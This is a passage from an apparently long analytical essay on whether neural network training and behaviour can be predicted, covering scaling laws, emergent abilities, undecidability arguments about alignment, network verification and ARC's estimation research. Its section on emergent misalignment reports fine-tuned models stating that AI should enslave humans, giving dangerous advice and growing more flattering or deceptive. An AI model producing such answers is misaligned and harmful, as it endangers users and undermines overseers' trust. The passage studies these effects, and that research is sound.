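Berenstain and Wilson also use different standards for "metaphysical". Berenstain's arguments support the claim that facts about shortcuts are objective, and the example of irrational numbers makes this hard to deny. Wilson's stricter standard requires the macrostate to be independent of the parts in some way, and neither irrational numbers nor a proof that no shortcut exists would establish that. In a passage that Keydel quotes, Bedau called the autonomy of cases such as the glider gun "ontological, not merely epistemological". The lack of a shortcut does not support this claim. Only his separate argument, that many different arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream of gliders, might support it.

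### Three claims of novelty

People who call knowledge by simulation new may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that knowledge by simulation is *new in degree*. This requires showing that each step is an ordinary inference and that there are far more steps than in earlier work. Both are easy to show for Life. Humphreys notes that people ran the first versions of Life by hand, as they did Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation. Computers have since extended the same procedure to runs that nobody could complete by hand. Frigg and Reiss could accept all this.

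A stronger claim is that knowledge by simulation is new in kind for human beings. The number of steps is not enough to support this claim, because a run of the R pentomino does not turn from one kind of knowledge into another at any particular step. The fact that no single person has checked everything is not enough either, because Clairaut and his colleagues already divided their work, and large scientific teams routinely do the same.

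A better argument for the second claim is that when we trust someone else's result, people have normally worked through every step. If I accept a result because a colleague calculated it, somebody has gone through the calculation, even if I haven't. When a large team divides a proof, someone has worked through each part. But nobody has gone through most of the steps in a long simulation, so we can't rely on people who know the result by having worked it out. Humphreys makes the related point that opacity in computational science has very different sources from opacity in a divided human project.

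However, scientific instruments already put people in a similar position. Nobody can sense the radio waves from a distant galaxy, so astronomers rely on a telescope and a chain of other devices to detect them. Defenders of the second claim therefore need to show that trusting a machine to reason differs in kind from trusting one to detect. One possible difference is that a person can check any step of a simulation by reasoning alone, although never all of them. But this makes simulation look more like ordinary mathematics, and the claim requires it to be different.

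The strongest claim is that knowledge by simulation is new in kind for any reasoner, excluding those, such as a hypothetical archangel, that can complete infinitely many steps at once. This claim needs a proof that none of the remaining reasoners has a shortcut to certain outcomes. The time hierarchy theorem provides part of this proof for families of problems, since it applies to every reasoner that works like a Turing machine. No such proof exists for particular processes such as Rule 30 started from one black cell.

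A proof of computational irreducibility would not by itself show that knowledge by simulation is a new epistemic category. It would establish how many steps every derivation must take, but each step could still be an ordinary inference. An irreducible derivation may show only that something happens and not why, because no shorter account of it exists. That would limit our understanding of the result, but our justification for believing it would be of the same kind as for the result of a long multiplication.

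## Predicting what training will produce

Training a neural network is also a long step-by-step calculation, and an expensive one, so people would like to know the outcome before they pay for it. Training starts with random values for the network's weights and repeatedly changes them to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's error on training examples. The basic rule is called gradient descent:

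w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L_t(w_t)

Here w_t is the list of weights after t steps, and L_t is the loss on the examples used at that step. The gradient ∇L_t points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction.

A computer can process many examples at once within a training step, but it cannot start the next step until it has the weights from the current one. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a language model from an open research project, lists 53,131 training steps for a network with 6.7 billion weights. Each step used about 131,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

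In Bedau's terms, the update rule is the microdynamic, and the training data and random starting weights are external conditions. The final loss and the ability to solve a certain kind of problem are both macrostates.

Some questions about this process are provably hard. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) shows that gradient descent can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. In the paper's construction, a weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. A few chosen training examples make the updates combine two of these values and write the result into a third weight, as a logic gate would. A longer list of examples evaluates a whole circuit, and each further pass through the list feeds the circuit's output back in as its input. Determining whether a certain weight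 ever becomes positive is therefore PSPACE-hard, at least as hard as the prediction problem that Huneman used.

The proof covers a simple classifier called a support vector machine and networks with one hidden layer. But it requires someone to choose the examples and their order so that they encode a circuit, which ordinary text does not do. Even in the support vector machines built this way, the weights end up close to a single best solution. Chatziafratis and colleagues describe the process as nearly converging when "viewed from afar" but astonishingly complex up close. Someone who wanted only the approximate final weights could ignore the computation, which happens in small movements around them.

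### A formula for very wide networks

Sometimes training has an exact formula. Suppose a network learns from a single example, and let e be the difference between its output and the correct answer. If the loss is e²/2, a small step of gradient descent changes the output by about −ηke, where k measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. (It is the sum of the squared sensitivities to each weight.) Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηk. If k never changes, the error after t steps is

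e_t = (1 − ηk)ᵗ e₀

With ηk = 0.01, a thousand steps reduce the error to about 0.004% of its starting value, and nobody has to compute the 999 steps in between.

In a linear model k is constant, which fits a remark by Chatziafratis and colleagues that their hardness result seems impossible for ordinary linear least squares. In a neural network k usually changes as the weights do, but Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given a suitable scale for the weights. Each weight hardly moves because the change in output is spread across so many of them. For many examples, k becomes a table K, called the *neural tangent kernel*, which records how a step on one example changes the output for another. The errors then follow e_t = (I − ηK)ᵗe₀, where I is the table that leaves every error unchanged, and a similar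 formula gives the network's answers to new inputs.

Real networks depart from this limit because their weights move far enough to change K. The layers of Marin's model are 3,328 units wide, and during training the units of such a network come to respond to useful patterns in the data, which researchers call feature learning. This cannot happen in Jacot's limit, where the inner units keep responding almost exactly as they did at random initialization. An infinitely wide network does learn features if its weights are scaled differently, but then no simple formula gives the result. The formula for Jacot's limit also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use another loss and more complex update rules.

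An exact expression can also take far more computation than the process it replaces, as with the formulas for prime numbers. Marin's model trained on about 7 billion tokens. A table with a row and a column for each token would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and solving the equations by the standard method would take roughly 10²⁹ operations, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for the training run itself.

### Scaling laws

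In practice, people use a shortcut that is not derived from the update rule. They train small networks, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the large network they want to build.

For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The usual curve, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, is

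L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from fitting the curve to small runs. E is a floor that no amount of training gets below, and the other terms are the excess due to a limited network and limited data.

Training takes an amount of computation C roughly proportional to N times D. Someone with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other, and the best trade keeps the two excess terms in a constant ratio. This requires N to grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), so the loss becomes

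L(C) = E + F/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

for some constant F. If α and β are both 0.3, for example, γ is 0.15, and ten times as much computation removes about 29% of the excess.

Marin publicly tested a law of this kind in 2026. Before training a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the run and was within 0.2% of the result. The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small networks trained on simulated or recorded sprays of particles, then trained five larger ones to test it. The law's predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

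These percentages make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because much of the loss is the floor E, which training cannot reduce. If the floor made up 80% of the final loss, an error of 0.2% in the total would be an error of 1% in the rest, which would still be very accurate.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors grow the further the curve is extrapolated. If the fitted exponent γ is wrong by 0.01, the predicted excess is off by about 6% for a run 300 times larger than the pilot runs, and by about 15% for one a million times larger. An error in the floor adds to this, and a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself.

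Researchers have also been badly wrong about the curve. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data, and several companies then built models that were too large for their training data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace much of the unreliability of small-scale laws to *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that people choose before a run. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no law. With 64 they found a clear but imprecise law, and only with 256 did they find an accurate one. Small models need this much searching because fewer combinations suit them. About 8% came close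 to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

A forecaster can also wait until a training run has started. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a test in which a language model was given the first fifth of a small network's loss curve, along with the network's design and training settings, and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for a forecast that the loss would stay where it was. Without the design and settings, the error was 0.58. The test covered a single run of a one-layer network, so it illustrates such forecasts more than it measures how well they work.

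A scaling law, like the law that patterns in 3-3 Life collapse, comes from observing other runs, and nobody has shown that it must hold for the next one. It is still a shortcut in the practical sense, because it gives a nearly correct answer for a small fraction of the work. The loss is easy to predict because it averages over a huge number of tokens. As in coarse-graining, the forecast succeeds by leaving out most of the detail. Two runs with different random starting weights, for example, normally finish with very different weights but almost the same loss.

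### Two meanings of "emergent"

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took this as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities.

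Wei's definition of emergence concerns extrapolation from small systems to large ones, whereas Bedau's weak emergence concerns derivation from a rule. A property can meet either definition without meeting the other. A glider in the Game of Life does not fit into a two-by-two square but does fit into a larger one, so it is absent at a small scale and present at a large one, and anyone can work this out without a simulation. The final loss of a language model is the opposite case, because it changes smoothly with size and is easy to extrapolate, yet nobody knows how to derive it from the update rule and the data without training a model.

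Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the sudden jumps might come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy for the whole answer |
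|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 seems to make no progress at first and then to acquire the ability quickly. A hundred-question test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero.

The objection is right that the score can jump without a jump in the model. Scoring whole answers is still reasonable, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and people who use a model for arithmetic care about whole answers. The objection also doesn't guarantee that the score can be forecast. In this example, the smooth quantity and the formula connecting it to the score are both known, but for most abilities somebody has to find them.

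### Forecasting individual abilities

Later work has used Schaeffer's idea to forecast performance. To predict scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, Marin's team first uses a scaling law to estimate the probability that the model will assign to the correct answers, then converts this probability into a score using a curve fitted to other people's models. For runs below about 10²¹ operations, the scores stay close to chance while the probabilities improve smoothly. Another method, PassUntil, lets a model try a problem until it succeeds, so that even a very small success rate can be measured and extrapolated.

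Such forecasts have a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models to predict how often a model with 12 billion weights would solve the problems in one benchmark. The predictions were useful if some of the smaller models were trained with at least a hundredth of the larger model's computation. When all of them were trained with less, the errors grew and the fitted curves became unreliable.

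Results also vary widely between tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of them in which as few as 39% of tasks followed a reliable trend. Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it falls and then rises again. They add that better scoring removes only some of this irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits every task, and that the average loss hides useful information about which tokens a model is getting better at. It instead trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from the individual token losses, which makes the forecaster a surrogate model for training.

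One finding suggests that training is more predictable than the failures imply. Lourie and colleagues describe 2025 work in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if their sizes, designs and settings differed. If this holds generally, such models go through the same stages as their loss falls, and we can use a scaling law to predict how far a future model will get. We still don't know what abilities models will have at losses that none has reached. We could find out for some of those losses by training a smaller model for longer, but only if it can reach them.

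Overall performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. An early analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, found that computation predicted the overall score on large collections of tasks moderately well. It predicted scores on individual tasks less well, but still better than each task's past average did. Epoch AI now maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. As of September 2026, it finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. The record rose from about 137 then to 162 in June 2026, and the 13 record-setting scores lie close to a straight line over time.

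The trend has already changed once. Among earlier models and later ones that did not reason, the record rose by only 6 points a year until February 2025. Extended to June 2026, that trend would have reached about 144, almost 19 points too low. If the present trend continues, a model that sets a record at the start of 2027 should score about 170, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 166 to 176. That interval assumes no similar change before then.

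The index's steady rise also reflects a whole industry, not just a training process, because it comes partly from companies spending more, collecting different data and inventing new methods. Someone who knew next year's score exactly would still not know which new problems the best model could solve or how it would behave toward users.

### Emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning*, in which people train a finished model further on a small set of examples, has produced unexpected behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for code with code that had a security flaw, and did not mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile or harmful to people. Some stated that AI should enslave humans, and others gave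 dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

They also ran a control, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) regards as defining the phenomenon. When the requests said the flawed code was for a computer security course, the same code produced hardly any misalignment. The model had therefore learned something from the apparent intention behind the answers.

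Researchers do not seem to have foreseen this. Before publication, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) also call the behaviour unexpected, and say that developers today discover it only by examining a model after training.

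Many fine-tuning datasets are now known to cause the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 from the literature, on subjects that include law, medicine and aesthetic taste. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three versions of a model, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport respectively, gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of questions outside those fields. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was more severe in larger models. In most cases the model had learned its task before it became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem.

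Chen and colleagues turned the question into a forecasting test. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. A forecaster sees a description of the model, a sample of the data and the kind of behaviour, and gives the probability that fine-tuning will make that behaviour clearly more common. In the final test, the behaviour became clearly more common in about 22% of cases.

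One measure of the forecasts is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45. A forecaster that the team designed for the task scored 0.80. It uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the behaviour was after other fine-tuning runs and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. The team fitted the formula to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 strongest, with datasets not used in the fitting.

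The gain in Brier score is more modest. Chen and colleagues use a version of the score that is half the one described earlier, so a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Their forecaster scored 0.134. The behaviour increased in 22% of cases, and forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17, so reading the data removed roughly a fifth of the error. The multiple-choice questions are also only a substitute for observing a model's behaviour in open conversation. When the team used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data, misalignment on the questions often fell, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

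### Irreducibility or missing theory

People discovered emergent misalignment by running the training, but their surprise is poor evidence that the process is irreducible. The triangles in the rows of hats also surprise people, even though a formula predicts them. Before 2025 hardly anyone had asked whether training on flawed code would change a model's opinions about humanity, so the failure to predict the answer is little evidence of how hard it was to predict.

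Later findings point towards missing theory. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined an open model with 14 billion weights and found a small set of patterns in its internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that carried the effect. Holding these patterns out during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, raised it to as much as 45.4%. The very first step of fine-tuning was already linked to the later misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict some of the variation in its scores afterwards. If the outcome depended on every detail of a long computation, such early signs would be unlikely. (Estimates read from the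 weights of a finished network are a separate matter.)

Failed forecasts of abilities do not establish irreducibility either. None of these studies measured how the computation needed for prediction grows with the length of training. They compared the forecasters available in 2025 and 2026, and a forecaster may have scored poorly because of a wrong curve, too few small training runs to learn from, or the lack of a good theory of the task.

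The exact final weights are a better candidate for computational irreducibility, though hardly anyone needs to predict them exactly. Each of the 53,131 updates in Marin's run depended on the last, and nobody knows how to skip any of them without changing the result. The proof by Chatziafratis and colleagues makes it very unlikely that a fast general method exists for predicting exact weights. But it doesn't settle how hard the prediction is for training on ordinary text, just as the P-completeness of Rule 110 doesn't settle how hard it is to predict Rule 110 from a random row.

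Most of the questions people care about concern properties more detailed than the loss but less detailed than the individual weights, and the evidence does not settle how much better theory could help predict them. Chen and colleagues' forecaster stopped improving after learning from about 1,000 past cases. That may reflect a limit of its four simple inputs, noise in the measurements, or something about training that no low-compute forecast can capture. Establishing the last explanation would require proving a lower bound for networks trained on realistic data, and no existing theorem comes close.

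## Predicting what a trained network will do without running it

When training ends, the weights stop changing and the developers have a complete copy of them. They are in the position of someone who has the rule of the Game of Life and a starting pattern. How much they can find out without running the network depends on whether they want to predict one answer, its behaviour on every possible input, or its behaviour over a long series of actions.

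A single answer is the easy case. One pass through a network takes a fixed amount of computation, roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 13 billion operations for Marin's model with 6.7 billion weights. A graphics processor can do that in a small fraction of a second. Irreducibility is about work that grows as people look further ahead, and in a single pass nothing grows, so people can simply run the network. (Language models usually choose each token at random, with probabilities that the network computes. The random draws are external conditions in Bedau's sense.)

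Nobody can test a network on every possible input. An input of only 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. Testers therefore try a sample, which shows common behaviour but may miss rare behaviour. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times daily.

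Long series of actions are even harder to predict. An *agent* is a program that lets a network use tools, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this until the task is finished. The network's input at each step depends on how websites, people and other programs have responded so far. These responses are also external conditions, and nobody has a list of them in advance. Small chances of failure also accumulate over many steps. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake over 10,000 steps.

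### Rice's theorem

Several papers argue that mathematics rules out any general guarantee about what an AI system will do. Most rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of how its code is written. "Never outputs the number 7" is such a property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

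The proof reduces the halting problem to this question. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs 7. Given any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, discards any output from Q, and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 if and only if Q halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume we already have a *judge*, a function that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. They call a model aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine this for every program. They also describe a program that defeats any proposed verifier. It runs the verifier on its own code, and if the verdict is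 "aligned", it gives an output that the judge rejects.

As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, Rice's theorem rules out a machine that can settle the question for every function, but not one that can settle it for a particular function. No theorem prevents a developer from proving something about her particular network, and she can choose a design that makes proofs easier.

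Melo and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify a finished system of unknown design. Their simplest example is a filter, in which the judge checks each output of the network. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The whole system then provably satisfies the judge on every input, even though nobody can predict the network's output. People can therefore sometimes guarantee a property of a system without predicting its behavior in detail.

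The guarantee is limited by the quality of the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing a judge is the main practical difficulty, because it has to express what people want. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that an agent does through a series of actions that each look acceptable.

### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues also propose that AI systems should always halt. An ordinary network halts on each pass because it has a fixed number of layers. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent repeats such runs in an outer loop, which needs its own limit, such as a counter that shuts the agent down.

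Guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment decidable, though Melo and colleagues say it would be. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some Turing machine for n steps, and outputs 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The program always stops, but whether it ever outputs 1 depends on whether the Turing machine ever halts, so no algorithm can answer that question for all programs of this kind. The inputs must also be limited in length. Melo and colleagues work through the case of a network that takes L bits, where trying all 2ᴸ inputs would settle the matter. They concede that this is intractable, and suggest examining the regions of input space within which a network behaves like a linear function.

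Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that limiting a system to finite means helps less with verifying its safety than it might seem to. Exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

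The mathematics is standard, but a developer usually needs a proof of one statement about the system she intends to release, rather than a method that works for every statement and every finite structure. She can't infer how difficult that proof will be from the difficulty of the worst statements.

Gumbau Mezquita's second argument, about systems that rewrite themselves, applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after a revision. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The application of the theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program outputs the same number whatever the input, and each revision adds 1 to that number. Call a program safe if it always produces an output and never outputs 7. A program that starts at 8 will output 9, 10, 11 and so on after successive revisions, so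 its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will always be safe. A program that starts at 6 becomes unsafe after one revision. This way of revising programs meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next revision will change its safety, even though the program that starts at 8 can be certified.

The paper also considers using one AI system to supervise another. It argues that a supervisor able to audit a general system must be just as general, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Coq's small set of rules was enough to check the proof of the four-colour theorem, and a modest checker could likewise verify a safety proof from a much more capable system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, called proof-carrying code,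 and fairly counts it among the strategies that give up some generality, speed or exactness. Developers may be willing to accept those losses.

### From universality to "irreducible behaviour"

The biologist and computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues make a broader claim. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* says appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, claims a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable. The reasoning is set out more fully in an earlier version, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. Its main steps are these:

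1. An AI system with general intelligence must be universal.
2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any formal framework rich enough to describe such a system contains true statements that it cannot prove.
3. The system will come across such statements and will have to use rules of thumb or outside data to deal with them.
4. Its behaviour will therefore be unpredictable and "irreducible", and nobody can fully control it.

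The last step does not follow from the others. A theorem-proving program can be given any number of unprovable statements and handle them all the same way, by stopping after a minute and reporting that it found no proof. Universality doesn't make everything a system does unpredictable either. A laptop is universal, apart from its limited memory, but programmers can prove that a particular program running on it sorts every list correctly.

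The word "irreducible" has also changed meaning. Wolfram and Zwirn use it to describe how much computation it takes to reach an outcome, while Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use it for behaviour that nobody can reduce to understandable principles in order to control it. A process can be irreducible in the first sense and still be controlled. For example, the network inside the filter that Melo and colleagues describe could be as hard to predict as Rule 110, and the judge would still block every output that failed its check.

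Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend an ecosystem of competing AI systems with different goals, so that no single one can dominate. They argue that the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially with their number, if they are independent. With ten systems and a 10% chance for each, that probability is one in 10 billion. However, the probability that at least one turns harmful is 65%, so the proposal depends on whether the others can restrain it. Their experiments don't test whether they can, or the mathematical claim. They had language models debate ethical questions while a person or other models provoked them, and measured how far the models' opinions moved.

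### Proofs and explanations for particular networks

Researchers have proved properties of particular neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that proves statements about networks built from *ReLUs*, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They applied it to small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved that some of these networks never give certain kinds of bad advice anywhere in a continuous range of situations. Testing individual inputs could not have proved this, because the range contains infinitely many.

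Exact methods of this kind become slow as networks grow. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time. Marin's language model has hundreds of thousands of times as many weights as one of the collision networks. Bad advice is also much harder to define precisely in a conversation than in a cockpit.

A proof would be easier to find if somebody understood how the network worked. In a 2024 essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that trained networks may have no mechanism simple enough for a person to describe briefly. He trained small systems based on cellular automata by making random changes to their rules and keeping the changes that did not make the results worse. The systems learned their tasks, but in ways that looked complicated and that he could not summarize. He suggests that training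 finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together and do the job, much as a builder can make a wall from irregular stones.

Wolfram's examples show that training can produce solutions with no apparent design, but not that it always does. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network treated the numbers as angles and combined them with the standard trigonometric formulas for adding angles. The task has a neat mathematical structure, so this example may be as unrepresentative as Wolfram's. Neither example settles what happens in large language models, which probably contain some mechanisms that people can describe and many that they cannot.

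Even if no person can describe a network's mechanism, a computer might be able to use a description of it to predict what the network will do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has built its research around this possibility. It expects a full explanation of a neural network to be about as long as the network, and perhaps just as unreadable.

### The matching sampling principle

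ARC wants to estimate averages, such as how often a model's output would be catastrophic over some range of inputs. The usual method is sampling. Suppose a network takes time T to process one input, and its output over random inputs has variance V. Averaging its outputs on 1/ε² random inputs takes time T/ε² and gives an expected squared error of ε²V. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs and gives a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation.

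In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that a method which reasons from the network's structure can always do at least as well. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*. For every type of network there should be an estimator G that receives the weights θ, an explanation π of their structure, and the tolerance ε. For any weights, there should be an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' own length, such that

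- G runs in time O(T/ε²)
- G's squared error is at most ε²V
- G is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure

This has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by dividing the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator must find the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error bound applies to the average error over all values of c. There are far too many values of c for a short explanation to include an answer for each.

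ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example of what the word excludes. Suppose a network takes n bits, a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0, and someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation has to estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it has checked, because nothing in the structure shows that the others behave the same way. This seems far too cautious for most purposes, but it makes sense if the network might behave well on test inputs and badly elsewhere. ARC expects that if a network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, which would let the estimator give the right answer.

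Another of ARC's examples shows how structure can save work. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its average output is about 0.49, and a sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 0.5. Suppose the explanation is that only the first ten bits affect the output. The estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average. But if it is limited to 512 runs, and the outputs follow no further pattern, it will do only slightly better than a sampler. ARC therefore conjectures only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in general, although it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

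The principle is compatible with computational irreducibility because an estimator has as much time as 1/ε² complete runs would take, so it never needs a shortcut for a single run. ARC includes the case where M is a universal Turing machine that stops after a million steps. If the principle holds, no one ever has to infer the results of unexamined runs from the results of many others. The principle remains a conjecture, and it depends on the belief that whenever a network's average differs from the result of a simple calculation by more than chance would explain, some describable structure is responsible.

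### Why structure matters most for rare events

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, they all hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect one catastrophe. Someone who knows that the three conditions for it are independent can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results, so about 3 million runs are enough.

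Three million runs is the bare minimum. A million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event, and estimating each probability to within about 10% would take around 100 million runs per condition, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. The assumption of independence is a much more serious problem. If whatever brings about the first condition also brings about the other two one time in a thousand, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the dependence. Independence therefore has to be established by a correct analysis of the network, because no practical number of runs could confirm it.

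The first systematic tests of such estimates used small language models. In a 2024 study, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often a model would produce a certain unlikely token on random inputs. One approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for that choice. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity and uses it to calculate how often that activity would reach the extreme values that produce the token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best, but both still required running the model many times.

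### Wide random networks

ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without running the network. It is for *multilayer perceptrons*, plain networks in which every unit in a layer receives a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The weights and inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs.

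A single unit shows how this is possible. Suppose a ReLU receives a normally distributed input z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its average output is

E[max(z, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ

which takes one line of arithmetic. A sampler would need about 340,000 random inputs to get the same number with a typical error of 0.001σ.

In a wide network, each unit adds up many weighted numbers, and such sums tend to follow a normal distribution. A similar formula therefore gives the approximate average for every unit in each layer. It is not exact because the sums are not perfectly normal, and because the units in a layer share their inputs and so are not independent. The algorithm tracks these departures with *cumulants*, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how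 far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, until it reaches the mean of the output.

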